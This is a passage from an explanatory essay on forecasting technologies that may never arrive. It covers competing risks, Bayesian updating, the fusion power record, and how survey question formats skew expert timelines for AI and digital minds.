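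The difference can be large. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, examined patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart failure. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, put the share who would die of cardiovascular causes within five years at 43.0%. It treats a patient who dies of cancer as censored, as if she had left the study and still faced the same risk of cardiovascular death as those who stayed in it. When Austin and colleagues accounted for the fact that a patient who dies of another cause can no longer die of a cardiovascular one, the figure fell to 36.8%. The 43.0% figure applies to a population in which nobody dies of anything else, and they doubt that such a population is of much interest to a doctor or a policymaker.

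The same calculation works for the earlier example of a feasible technology with an average wait of 20 years and a 1% yearly chance of a permanent ban, if a catastrophe replaces the ban.

| | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in the actual world | 58% | 79% | 83% |
| Chance of arrival in a world without catastrophes | 63% | 92% | 100% |
| Chance of arrival, leaving out futures in which a catastrophe has come first | 66% | 94% | 100% |

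The first two rows differ more in later years because the risk of a catastrophe accumulates. Caviola and Saad likewise argue that taking catastrophes into account should lower estimates about digital minds the most for later years.

The third row is higher than the second because leaving out the futures in which a catastrophe comes first removes mostly those in which the technology would have arrived late. The average wait is under 17 years in the futures where the technology arrives, compared with 20 years in a world without catastrophes. So "if it arrives" and "if there are no catastrophes" give different dates even when only a catastrophe could prevent the technology from arriving.

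Forecasts that each assume a competing event can't happen also can't be added together. If the technology could not arrive, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would be 39%. Adding this to the 92% chance of arrival without catastrophes gives 131%. When both are possible, there is a 79% chance that the technology comes first, a 16% chance that a catastrophe does, and a 5% chance that neither happens within the 50 years. Austin and colleagues warn of the same error with causes of death, where the separate Kaplan–Meier estimates for each cause add up to more than the estimate for death from any cause.

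Competing events can reverse the apparent effect of a policy. Suppose a crash programme would raise the technology's yearly rate of arrival from 5% to 6%, but its haste would also raise the yearly rate of catastrophes from 1% to 3%. In a world without catastrophes, the programme would make arrival by any given date more likely. When catastrophes can happen, it raises the chance of arrival within 10 years from 38% to 40%, but lowers the chance within 20 years from 58% to 56% and the chance of ever getting the technology from 83% to 67%. Young and colleagues would call the effect in a world without catastrophes a direct effect, and the effect when they can happen a total effect.

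A factor that raises the rate of an event may not raise its probability, because the probability also depends on the rates of competing events, as *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* (2020) explains. This complication led Fine and Gray to develop a model that statisticians now use widely. Their paper, *A Proportional Hazards Model for the Subdistribution of a Competing Risk* (1999), relates each factor directly to the cumulative probability of the event being studied. To do this, the model keeps people in the calculation after a competing event has made that event impossible for them. *Multiple Imputation of Missing Covariates When Using the Fine–Gray Model* (2025) expresses this mathematically by giving those people an infinite waiting time, and a forecaster can treat "never" the same way.

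The Ontario patients provide a real example. Among patients who were still alive, those with cancer died of heart disease at nearly the same rate as those without it (a ratio of 0.96). In Fine and Gray's model, which reflects how many patients eventually die of heart disease, the ratio was 0.82. It was lower because cancer killed some patients before heart disease could, not because cancer protected the heart.

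Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in public forecasting competitions, made both conditional and unconditional forecasts in 2022. Eleven members gave a pooled probability of 81% that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, "barring" an earlier catastrophe. They gave 73% for AGI by 2100 without that condition. If both questions were about the same event, and "barring" means leaving out futures in which a catastrophe comes first, the two figures imply a 10% chance that one does. If it instead means imagining a world without catastrophes, and the technology and catastrophes each arrive at a constant rate, the implied chance is 13%. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the questions came from different sources and defined the technology differently, which may account for part of the gap.

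The calculations above also assume that catastrophes strike regardless of how close the technology is. Austin and colleagues think such independence may be fairly rare in medicine, and it may be rare for technologies too. A government might ban a technology precisely because engineers are about to finish it. Many of the futures in which the technology was coming soonest would then include a ban, and a forecaster who treated the futures with a ban as typical would underestimate how quickly the technology would arrive without one. The forecast also depends on how the catastrophes are avoided. A world that avoided nuclear war through strict international control of research might also develop technology more slowly.

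### Should forecasts have background conditions?

The main argument for background conditions is that they let experts forecast the part they know about. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect the course of AI. A researcher who gives an unconditional forecast has to predict wars, elections and budget votes, and her guesses may be no better than anybody else's. If her forecast is conditional, she can focus on the technology, and somebody who studies wars or budgets can estimate how likely the condition is to hold.

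Conditional forecasts are also more useful for some decisions. The government in the fusion example wants to know what its money would buy, which it can learn by comparing 50% with 21% for year 14 but not from the unconditional 39%. The AI Futures Project gives a similar reason for its choice. It considers a forecast of the fastest feasible progress more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown. Its model can now predict the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development, so the group could in principle publish forecasts for a slowdown as well.

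Leaving out a condition does not guarantee unconditional answers, either, whereas stating one at least gives everyone the same condition. When Caviola and Saad asked respondents to explain their dates for digital minds, an earlier catastrophe was by far the most common barrier they mentioned, but nobody knows whether those who didn't mention catastrophes had accounted for them. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project made different assumptions even though they worked in one small group.

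The counterargument is that conditions get lost, sometimes in the same paper that first reports the forecast. The abstract of Müller and Bostrom's paper reports a one in two chance of high-level machine intelligence "around 2040-2050" without mentioning that respondents had to assume no major disruption. Caviola and Saad's abstract reports that many respondents expected digital minds to multiply rapidly after the first one. It omits that, for this question, respondents had to assume the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, which the report's summary mentions only in a footnote. The median probability of any digital mind by 2040 was only 40%, so the finding describes futures that the typical respondent thought less likely than not.

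Combining forecasts made under different conditions can produce figures that are, strictly speaking, neither conditional nor unconditional. Adamczewski, for example, pools the ESPAI answers about tasks with those about occupations, so half the weight in his curve comes from people who assumed no disruption and half from people who did not have to. He argues that readers will remember a single headline figure whatever the researchers do, so it should reflect both questions. He mentions the difference in conditions in a footnote but leaves it out of the summary he recommends to other writers, which is that the median expert thinks automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

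He also looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven of them reported a date for one of the two milestones. Six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both, so the forecast reported most often is the one with a condition that can be left out. Authors can state the condition with the forecast. Grace and colleagues begin the relevant sentence of their abstract with "If science continues undisrupted", and the AI Futures Project states its condition next to its headline forecasts.

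The damage from a lost condition depends on how likely it was to fail and how much difference its failure would make. Rearranging the law of total probability gives

P(A | C) − P(A) = (1 − P(C)) × (P(A | C) − P(A | not C)).

The error can therefore never exceed the chance that the condition fails. If a forecaster is 95% sure that no major disruption will occur, a reader who forgets the condition is wrong by at most five percentage points. The error can be larger when the condition may well fail. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if progress is as fast as technically feasible. A reader who sees a 50% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and thinks a slowdown would cut the 60% to 30%, would put the unconditional probability at 45%.

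## How should the forecast change as years pass without the technology?

Each year that passes without a technology is evidence, though often weak, that it will never arrive. For the invented technology, imagine ten equally likely futures. It eventually arrives in six of them and never arrives in the other four. By 8.1 years from now, it will have arrived in two of the six. If it still hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster can rule out those two, leaving four futures in which it arrives later and four in which it never does. Her probability of eventual arrival has then fallen from 60% to 50%.

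Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general formula. Let S = 1 − G(t), the chance that a technology which will eventually arrive has not done so after t years. The futures in which it is still to come have a combined probability of p × S, and those in which it never comes still have 1 − p. After t years without arrival, the probability of eventual arrival is therefore

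p × S / (p × S + 1 − p).

In terms of odds, the forecaster simply multiplies p/(1 − p) by S. For the invented technology, the odds halve every 13.9 years.

| Years waited | Probability of eventual arrival | Chance of arrival in the next 10 years | Conditional median | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 24% | 13.9 years away | 36 years away |
| 5 | 54% | 21% | 13.9 years away | 53 years away |
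| 8 | 50% | 20% | 13.9 years away | 118 years away |
| 20 | 36% | 14% | 13.9 years away | none |
| 40 | 17% | 7% | 13.9 years away | none |

The unconditional median moves back by much more than a year for each year that passes without the technology, and just after the eighth year there is no longer an unconditional median. The conditional median stays 13.9 years away throughout, because with an exponential wait the time remaining doesn't depend on the time already waited. A forecaster who publishes only the conditional median will therefore repeat "about 14 years, if it comes" for decades. Readers will think she never learns from experience, because she doesn't publish p, her probability that the technology will ever arrive, which she has lowered a great deal.

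A long decline in p doesn't show that the original 60% was too high. At the start, the forecaster gives a 38% chance that the technology will arrive within 20 years, which would raise p to 100%, and a 62% chance that it won't, which would lower p to 36%. Weighted by their chances, these two values of p average 60%, so she has no reason to lower her forecast in advance.

How much she should lower p depends on how soon she expected the technology. If she had expected an average wait of 200 years, 20 years without it would lower p only from 60% to 58%. She may also be unsure of the average wait. Suppose it is 20 years in half of the futures where the technology arrives and 100 years in the other half. After 20 years without arrival, p falls to 47% instead of 36%, because the technology may just be slow to arrive. Her conditional median also moves, from 28 years away to 41. So even a forecaster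 who always assumes arrival should usually change how many years away she puts it, unless she is sure of the yearly chance.

### The hope function

The chance of success in the next year can rise while the chance of eventual success falls. Suppose researchers have a fixed list of approaches that will take 40 years to work through. There is a 60% chance that one of them works, and the working approach is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. If the technology arrives, the average wait is again 20 years.

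| Years waited | Exponential wait: ever arrives | Exponential wait: arrives next year | Evenly spread wait: ever arrives | Evenly spread wait: arrives next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2.9% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 48% | 2.3% | 53% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.7% | 43% | 2.1% |
| 30 | 25% | 1.2% | 27% | 2.7% |
| 39 | 18% | 0.9% | 4% | 3.6% |

After 39 years on the fixed list, the technology will almost certainly never arrive, yet its chance of arriving in the coming year is higher than ever before. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) call the chance that a search ever succeeds long-term hope, and the chance that it succeeds at the next step short-term hope. They illustrate the difference between the two kinds of wait with a man in the dark trying a bunch of keys that may be the wrong one. If he sets each failed key aside, his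 short-term hope rises as the bunch runs out. If he is drunk and keeps retrying failed keys, both hopes fall, as they do with the exponential wait. Research is presumably somewhere in between, since laboratories rule out some approaches but also think of new ones.

To find out whether people reason this way, Falk and colleagues gave 61 psychology undergraduates and high-school students two problems each. In one, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and the searcher opens the drawers one by one without finding it. In the other, a bus has a 60% chance of still running that night and, if so, is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. In some versions the students judged the probability of eventual success, and in others the probability of success at the next step. They gave numbers in some versions, and in others said only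 whether the probability had gone up or down.

As the wait for the bus grows from five to 15 to 25 minutes, the correct long-term probability falls from 56% to 43% to 20%, while the correct short-term probability rises from 11% to 14% to 20%. Nobody got all three numbers right in any version that asked for numbers. Most participants (35) sensed that the long-term probability falls, but only 12 also saw that the short-term probability rises.

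About two thirds of the answers kept one of the probabilities constant. Some participants never changed the long-term probability. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept the chance for each drawer or interval at its starting value, which made the long-term probability fall too fast, to 50%, 30% and 10% for the bus. Falk and colleagues suspect that introductory statistics was partly to blame. Students learn that earlier coin tosses give no information about the next one, and some wrongly concluded that empty drawers are uninformative too.

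People did better on the desk problem when it was easier to picture. In a revised version, the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter was certain to be in one of the ten. A third of a new group of 54 solved this version, as did more than half of a later group of 109, averaged over the two questions. But when the same people then got the bus problem, none of them solved it. These were students answering puzzles, and professional forecasters might do better. Still, the possibility that a technology is impossible resembles the bus problem more than the desk problem, because it has nothing like the locked drawers to help forecasters picture it.

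### The fusion record

According to an old joke, fusion power is always 30 years away. If that were true, it would match the constant conditional median of the invented technology. Published forecasts are less regular. In 1968 the nuclear engineer David Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that reaching the grid might take 20 to 30 years more, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. Official plans followed, including the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) and the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990), which a panel of scientists and executives wrote for the US energy secretary. The two most recent dates below come from a list that Takeda, Keeley and Managi compiled in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy* (2023).

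| Year | Forecast or plan | Date given | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Rose, fusion power on the grid | 1993–2003 | 25–35 |
| 1976 | ERDA's reference case, demonstration reactor | 1998 | 22 |
| 1990 | Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 |
| 2012 | European roadmap, fusion electricity | 2050 | 38 |
| 2021 | US National Academies, pilot plant | 2040 | 19 |

The expected date hardly changed between 1968 and 1976, then slipped by 27 years between 1976 and 1990. The later entries are harder to compare because they come from different continents and describe different plants, but the latest American date is only 15 years later than the date forecast in 1990.

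Takeda and colleagues collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that said how far away fusion was. Their fitted curve puts a first power plant 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. They conclude that progress is accelerating. These figures correspond to arrival dates of about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041, so the expected date slipped by almost three decades between 1993 and 2013 and then stayed the same. However, the data are poor. About a quarter of the entries repeat or vary the joke that fusion is always decades away, and Takeda and colleagues counted these as the writers' own expectations.

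None of the forecasts in the table included a probability that fusion power would never arrive. The 1990 committee admitted that it was "uncertain that this promise will become reality", but gave no probability. So the record doesn't show whether the forecasters were lowering p as the dates slipped.

Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, blames fusion's delays on a lack of money. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, he writes that for much of the time governments funded the work at a "sub-critical level", and that budgets collapsed after oil prices fell in the 1980s. A fusion researcher has an obvious interest in this explanation, but in 1976 ERDA's planners had already tied fusion's arrival to the level of effort. Of the five levels they described, the most intense aimed at a demonstration plant around 1990, and the middle one at 1998. At the lowest level,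 they warned, a practical fusion power system "might never be built". By 1990 the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee was reporting that the American budget for magnetic fusion had shrunk while other countries' had grown. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021), a less authoritative source, puts average American spending at $1 billion a year from 1975 to 1982 and $300–400 million from 2000 to 2012.

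If the money never came, missed dates are much weaker evidence about p. Suppose the hypothetical technology has an average wait of 20 years at full effort, but its researchers get only a third of the funding they need and progress at a third of the speed. Twenty calendar years then amount to fewer than seven years of full effort, and p falls only to 52%, compared with 36% at full effort. A forecaster should measure the wait in effort, as far as she can. But if she expects funding to fail permanently, she has a separate reason to lower p.

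The other explanation is optimism, since some forecasts failed too early for the American budget cuts to explain them. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* mentions a 1960 report that forecast about 250 fusion power plants in Europe within 20 years. More recently, private companies have missed their own target dates. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists several, including Helion's prediction of scientific breakeven by 2017 and Tri Alpha's prediction of a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. Manheimer expects all the private companies to fail and set out to collect broken promises, so his list can't show how often such promises are kept.

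In practice both explanations probably apply, and both make the slipping dates weaker evidence that fusion power will never arrive. If the original dates were too early, even a fusion programme that was going to succeed would have missed them. A forecaster should therefore mainly move the conditional date back, but should also adjust p somewhat, because people who were too optimistic about when fusion would arrive may also have been too optimistic about whether it would.

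### Priors that include impossibility

A plasma physicist with 60 years in the field recalled in a letter to Physics Today that the reactor was promised in 10 years when the research programmes were 10 years old, and in 30 years when they were 30 years old. This recollection doesn't match the plans above very well, but the pattern is close to what a forecaster should predict if she knows nothing about the yearly chance of success.

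Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that every yearly chance of arrival from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n years without the technology, the probability of a further m years without it is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), by Laplace's rule of succession. This probability is one half when m is n + 1, so after 30 years the median arrival date is 31 years away. The median date moves later because each year without the technology makes a low yearly chance more plausible.

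However, Laplace's rule assigns zero probability to the technology never arriving, because the probability of continued failure shrinks to zero as m grows. To allow for impossibility, the forecaster has to give it some probability in her *prior*, which is the set of beliefs she holds before taking the years of failure into account.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a model of this family to estimate when AGI would arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the model as a sequence of trials that each succeed or fail. A trial could be a calendar year, or a given amount of research or computing power. Davidson's central estimate was a probability of about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%. One extension of the model assigned some probability to AGI being impossible. The central estimate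 is now of historical interest, and Davidson meant it as a starting point to revise as evidence came in.

An invented example shows how much the probability given to the technology being impossible matters. Suppose that a technology, if possible, has a 1% chance of arriving in the first year. The forecaster lowers this annual chance after each year without the technology, using a version of Laplace's rule in which a possible technology has a 99/(99 + n) probability of not arriving within n years. Suppose also that fifty years have passed without it.

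| Starting weight on "impossible" | Weight after 50 years | Chance of arrival in the next 15 years | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9.1% | 149 years away |
| 10% | 14% | 7.8% | 209 years away |
| 20% | 27% | 6.6% | 329 years away |
| 40% | 50% | 4.6% | none |

Raising the starting weight from zero to 10% barely changes the forecast for the next 15 years, but it moves the median 60 years later. With a starting weight of 40%, there is no median. A forecaster interested only in the near future therefore doesn't need to choose the starting weight very precisely, as long as it is small.

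A forecaster's starting probability of "never" matters more when the wait has been long compared with what she expected. For the invented technology, a 1% starting chance of "never" grows to 17% after 60 years, and a 10% chance grows to 69%. If she starts at exactly zero, she stays there however long she waits. So she should start at zero only for technologies that are certain to arrive, and it is hard to think of many.

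Years without the technology also do little to distinguish "never" from "extremely late". Muehlhauser and Salamon made a similar point in 2012, in a passage included in the notes to an online copy of Falk and colleagues' chapter. If AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance of 56 years passing without it, as they had by then, would have been only 0.3%. But those 56 years do almost nothing to distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million.

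### Progress and mere waiting

Research results should also change the forecast. To take a result into account, the forecaster multiplies the odds of eventual arrival by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that result if the technology will eventually arrive, divided by the probability of seeing it if the technology never will. Suppose a successful prototype is four times as likely in the first case as in the second. For the invented technology, a successful prototype tomorrow would raise p from 60% to 86%. The odds halve with every 13.9 years that pass without arrival, so it would take nearly 28 years without arrival to cancel the effect.

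Few results are that decisive, and much depends on why the technology might never arrive. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California achieved laser ignition, a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser beams delivered. The 1990 committee had hoped to see this before 2000 if earlier experiments went well. According to the Long Now Foundation, its founder Danny Hillis forecast in 2010 that the breakthrough would come in 2020. Someone who lowered the probability of ignition a little after each missed date would have been reasoning correctly, even though ignition eventually happened.

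That settled whether controlled ignition was possible, but it settled much less about commercial power. The output was only about 1% of the input once the energy needed to create the laser beams is included (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). A forecaster who mainly doubted that controlled ignition was physically possible should have raised p sharply, but one who doubted that a plant could ever pay for itself had much less reason to.

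Suppose the invented technology's 40% chance of "never" consists of 10 percentage points for physical impossibility and 30 for excessive cost. After 20 years without arrival, p is 36%. An experiment then proves that the technology is physically possible but provides no evidence about cost. This removes the 10 points, and p rises to 42%. If the whole 40% had been for physical impossibility, p would have risen to 100%.

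Evidence can also lower p without any waiting. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, argue that large magnetic reactors burning deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, have no future as civilian power plants. A plant supplying one gigawatt of electricity would use about 160 kg of tritium a year, while the laboratories they list store less than 100 grams each. The plant would have to make its own tritium using the same fast neutrons that carry most of its energy, which Rafelski and Steinmetz consider harder than scaling up today's experiments. If they are right, such a plant is unlikely ever to sell electricity, however long the research has been running. But they work on rival approaches and are far more hopeful about those. They expect a fusion reactor unrelated to ITER, the giant international magnetic experiment, to be operating before 2039.

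## How should forecasters be asked?

The wording of a question can prevent a forecaster from expressing doubt that the technology will ever arrive. The forecaster in the invented example gives the technology a 60% chance of arriving and expects an average wait of 20 years if it does. She would answer questions in five common formats as follows.

| Format | Sample wording | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
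| Fixed-year | "How likely is the technology to have arrived within 10 years? Within 50 years?" | 24%; 55% |
| Fixed-probability | "In how many years will the chance that it has arrived reach 10%? 50%? 90%?" | 3.6 years; 36 years; no true answer |
| Fixed-probability with a "never" box | The same questions, with a box to tick if the chance will never get that high | 3.6 years; 36 years; "never" |
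| Time intervals | "Divide 100% between: within 10 years; in 11 to 50 years; later or never" | 24%; 31%; 45% |
| Two steps | "How likely is the technology ever to arrive? Supposing it does, by when is it as likely as not to have arrived?" | 60%; 14 years |

She can always answer a fixed-year question, because the technology has some probability of arriving by any date. Each answer is a point on her unconditional curve, but the 45% left over after year 50 combines a late arrival with none at all. Asking her for a probability for each time interval gives the same information, since 24% and 31% add up to the 55% for year 50. With intervals, though, she also has to assign the remaining 45%, so she is more likely to think about it. If the survey splits the last interval into "later" and "never", she can also record her 40% for "never".

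In a fixed-probability question, forecasters give the date by which they think the technology will have arrived with a set probability, such as 50% or 90%. No such date exists if a forecaster's probability that the technology will ever arrive, p, is below the set probability. Adding a "never" box lets her answer anyway, but her answers reveal only a range for p. For example, if she gives a date for 50% and ticks "never" for 90%, her p is between 50% and 90%.

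In the two-step format, forecasters give p directly, but a single conditional date adds only one more point on the curve, in this case a 30% chance of arrival by year 14. Researchers who need the whole curve have to ask for several dates.

### Questions without a "never" option

Suppose another forecaster puts 30% on "never", so there is no date by which she thinks the technology is 90% likely to have arrived. If a survey requires one, any year she enters will misstate her view. She might assume, without saying so, that the technology will arrive, and give her conditional 90% date. If she expects an average wait of 20 years on that assumption, that date is 46 years away, when her unconditional probability of arrival is only 63%. Or she might enter an enormous number to stand for "never".

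*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the form of the question can matter. It reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would exist that experiences the world from its own point of view, for example by seeing or by feeling pain. Some respondents gave the probability that such a system would exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100. The others gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, in a box that accepted any year from 1950 onwards but not "never". Everyone then gave a separate probability that no such system would ever exist.

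| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability for 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year for 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for 90% | 2100 | 2075 |
| Probability of "never" | 10% (mean 29%) | 25% (mean 37%) |

At least half of the public put 25% or more on "never", so there is no year by which they could think arrival 90% likely. If the people who got the fixed-probability questions were typical in this respect, their median answer for 90% should have been "never" instead of 2075. At least a quarter of the public put 70% or more on "never", so they could not give a year for 50% either. At least half of the researchers put 10% or more on "never", so their probability of arrival could at best approach 90% in the very distant future, but the researchers' median answer for 90% was 2100.

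The fixed-probability answers also make the public look less sceptical than it is. Its median 90% year is 25 years earlier than the researchers', even though it gave a lower median probability for 2100 and a higher one for "never". (The groups' mean 90% years do not differ significantly.)

Dreksler and colleagues caution that the missing option may have made the fixed-probability forecasts earlier and so less reliable. Their supplementary results support this. To compare the two formats, they fitted a curve to each respondent's answers. For members of the public who got the fixed-probability questions, the curves give an average probability of 78% by 2100. Adding the public's mean of 37% for "never" gives an impossible total of 115%. The calculation is approximate because the 37% includes people who got the other format, but rounding cannot explain the extra 15 percentage points.

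The fixed-year answers fit together much better. Among the people who gave them, the means were:

| | By 2100 | Never | Remainder: after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| US public | 58% | 37% | 5% |

The researchers left 39% and the public 42% for arrival after 2100 or never. Readers know only from the answers about "never" that most of this is doubt about whether such a system will ever exist. The averages could still hide contradictory answers. A respondent who gave 70% for arrival by 2100 and 50% for "never" would have contradicted herself, because the two add up to more than 100%, but someone else's low numbers could have offset hers.

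The survey's checks would not have caught her. Dreksler and colleagues excluded respondents whose probabilities fell over time or whose years got earlier as the probability rose. Few seem to have failed. In the fixed-year group, 265 researchers passed, compared with 269 who answered a follow-up question, and for the public the figures were 368 and 385. The published exclusion rules don't include checking the dates against the answer about "never".

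They also excluded any year from 9999 onwards. This sensibly stops a few absurd numbers from dominating an average, but some of those numbers may have come from people who wanted to answer "never". Researchers gave 244 valid answers for the 50% year and 239 for the 90% year, apparently because of this exclusion. Deleting those answers makes the group look slightly more confident of arrival than it is. The 2023 ESPAI survey also received some enormous answers. According to Adamczewski, the mean wait for a 90% chance that machines could do every occupation was about a million years, while the median was 100.

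### One question, two readings

Respondents may interpret a question differently even when they can leave it blank. In 2011, a census of LessWrong's readers asked for the year of the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI starts to advance too fast for people to follow. One respondent said afterwards that he had counted all futures, including those without a singularity, and understood that anyone who thought a singularity less than 50% likely should leave the answer blank. He added that the literal wording suggested giving a date assuming a singularity would happen. Another respondent had given a conditional date of this kind because he thought it gave a better picture of when people expected the singularity.

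The invented technology shows what happens when a survey mixes the two readings. All four respondents below expect an average wait of 20 years if the technology arrives.

| Respondent | Probability of eventual arrival | Reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | Counts all futures | 36 years |
| Ben | 60% | Supposes arrival | 14 years |
| Carla | 40% | Supposes arrival | 14 years |
| David | 40% | Counts all futures | blank |

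Ana and Ben have identical beliefs but give dates 22 years apart. Carla thinks the technology will probably never arrive and Ana thinks it probably will, yet Carla's date is much earlier. David has the same beliefs as Carla but left his answer blank, so the results don't include him. Someone who sees only the three dates can't correct for these problems, because she doesn't know how each forecaster read the question or why David didn't answer.

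Averaging the dates doesn't help either. One participant in the 2011 discussion pointed out that a single person who thinks a technology has a 50.01% chance of ever arriving could distort the mean if she counted all futures, including those in which it never arrives. For the invented technology, she would answer 170 years. If the curve flattened more slowly, her answer could be thousands of years.

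Survey writers can prevent the confusion by adding a few words to the question. They can write "Count every possible future, including those in which the technology never arrives" to get an unconditional forecast, or "Suppose that the technology does arrive at some point" to get a conditional one. If respondents have to give a date, the unconditional version also needs a "never" box.

### What intervals lose

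Questions that ask people to choose an interval are easy to answer, which makes them popular for live polls. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants voted on the period in which machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The organisers didn't publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them.

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
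| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Offering "never" as a separate answer was an improvement on "later or never", but the poll still leaves out a lot. "More than 50 years" covers both 51 years and 5,000. Each participant had one vote, so the 41% for "never" is a share of people, not a probability. Some of them may have been certain that machines would never do it, while others may have thought this only more likely than not.

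Participants could also have chosen different answers with the same beliefs. Suppose that everyone in the room assigned these probabilities:

| Within 10 years | 11 to 25 years | 26 to 50 years | More than 50 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 45% |

Somebody who voted for the most likely outcome would choose "never". Somebody who voted for the median would choose "more than 50 years", because the cumulative probability is 30% after 50 years and eventually reaches 55%. Somebody who took "earliest" to mean the first period with any real chance of success might choose "within 10 years". A poll of people who agreed completely could therefore have split evenly between "more than 50 years" and "never", as the actual poll did.

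This problem disappears if respondents divide 100% among the intervals instead of choosing one. Pollsters still have to choose the boundaries carefully. Another question at AI@50 offered "within the next 100 years or more", which covers every possible date. In a preliminary question, Dreksler and colleagues asked for the earliest year in which an AI system would be more than 50% likely to have subjective experience. The options were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never", so a respondent whose answer was 2060 had no suitable option.

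Leaving out "never" can also make the results impossible to interpret. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll, reported by the AI researcher Donald Michie in 1973, that asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show adult human intelligence. The shares for the five periods, the last of them "more than 50 years", add up to only 62%. The other 38% may have thought it would never happen, or may not have answered.

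### Years or probabilities?

Survey respondents give different forecasts depending on whether they are asked for years or for probabilities, although a forecaster with a complete set of beliefs would describe the same curve either way. ESPAI gave half of its respondents fixed-year questions and the other half fixed-probability questions, and the two halves produced quite different forecasts. The figures below are the median answers that Adamczewski reports for the 2023 survey.

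| Milestone | Fixed-probability answers | Fixed-year answers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 10% by 5 years; 50% by 20 years; 90% by 50 years | 10% within 10 years; 30% within 20 years; 50% within 40 years |
| Machines can do every occupation | 10% by 40 years; 50% by 70 years; 90% by 100 years | 0% within 10 years; 2% within 20 years; 10% within 50 years |

For tasks, the date with even odds is 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other. The answers also differ for occupations, though by less than it first appears. The fixed-year format gives 10% within 50 years and the fixed-probability format gives 50% by 70 years, but both answers could lie on a single curve that rises steeply in between. It is fairer to compare the formats at year 50, where a straight line between the fixed-probability answers for years 40 and 70 gives about 23%, compared with 10% in the fixed-year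 format.

The same thing happened with much narrower milestones, such as AI being able to do the job of a retail salesperson. The median respondent in the fixed-year group gave a 50% chance of this by 2043. In the fixed-probability group, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or earlier.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that fixed-year questions also produced later forecasts in the 2016 survey, not only from AI experts but also from workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. But AI Impacts calls the evidence modest, had not seen the effect outside these surveys, and does not know which format gives more reliable answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also lists as a limitation of such surveys that experts' answers are sensitive to wording.

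The cause is also unknown. Respondents may find it difficult to answer "never" to a fixed-probability question, which would make the reported dates earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap for tasks is already present at 10%, and nearly everyone who takes the milestone seriously would expect its probability to reach that level eventually. It is also hard to believe that many AI researchers wanted to answer "never" about retail salespeople.

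Another possibility is that respondents take hints from the question. When asked when the chance will reach 90%, they may infer that it will get that high, perhaps within a period worth asking about. A question about the next 10 years gives them no reason to infer this, so they can comfortably answer 0%. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the years and probabilities they name. If it is right, respondents asked about 20, 50 and 100 years should give different probabilities for year 20 than respondents asked about 5, 10 and 20 years.

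It would also help to ask the same people in both formats. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that each ESPAI respondent got only one format throughout, to reduce confusion. That is a good reason, but as a result the survey can't show whether individuals would contradict themselves or notice if they did.

In their survey about subjective experience, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the question formats in respondents' median dates. But for researchers and the public combined, the average probabilities from the fitted curves differ between formats at both ends of the curves.

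| Year | Fixed-year format | Fixed-probability format |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 4% |
| 2034 | 38% | 28% |
| 2050 | 50% | 53% |
| 2100 | 65% | 77% |
| 2200 | 73% | 88% |

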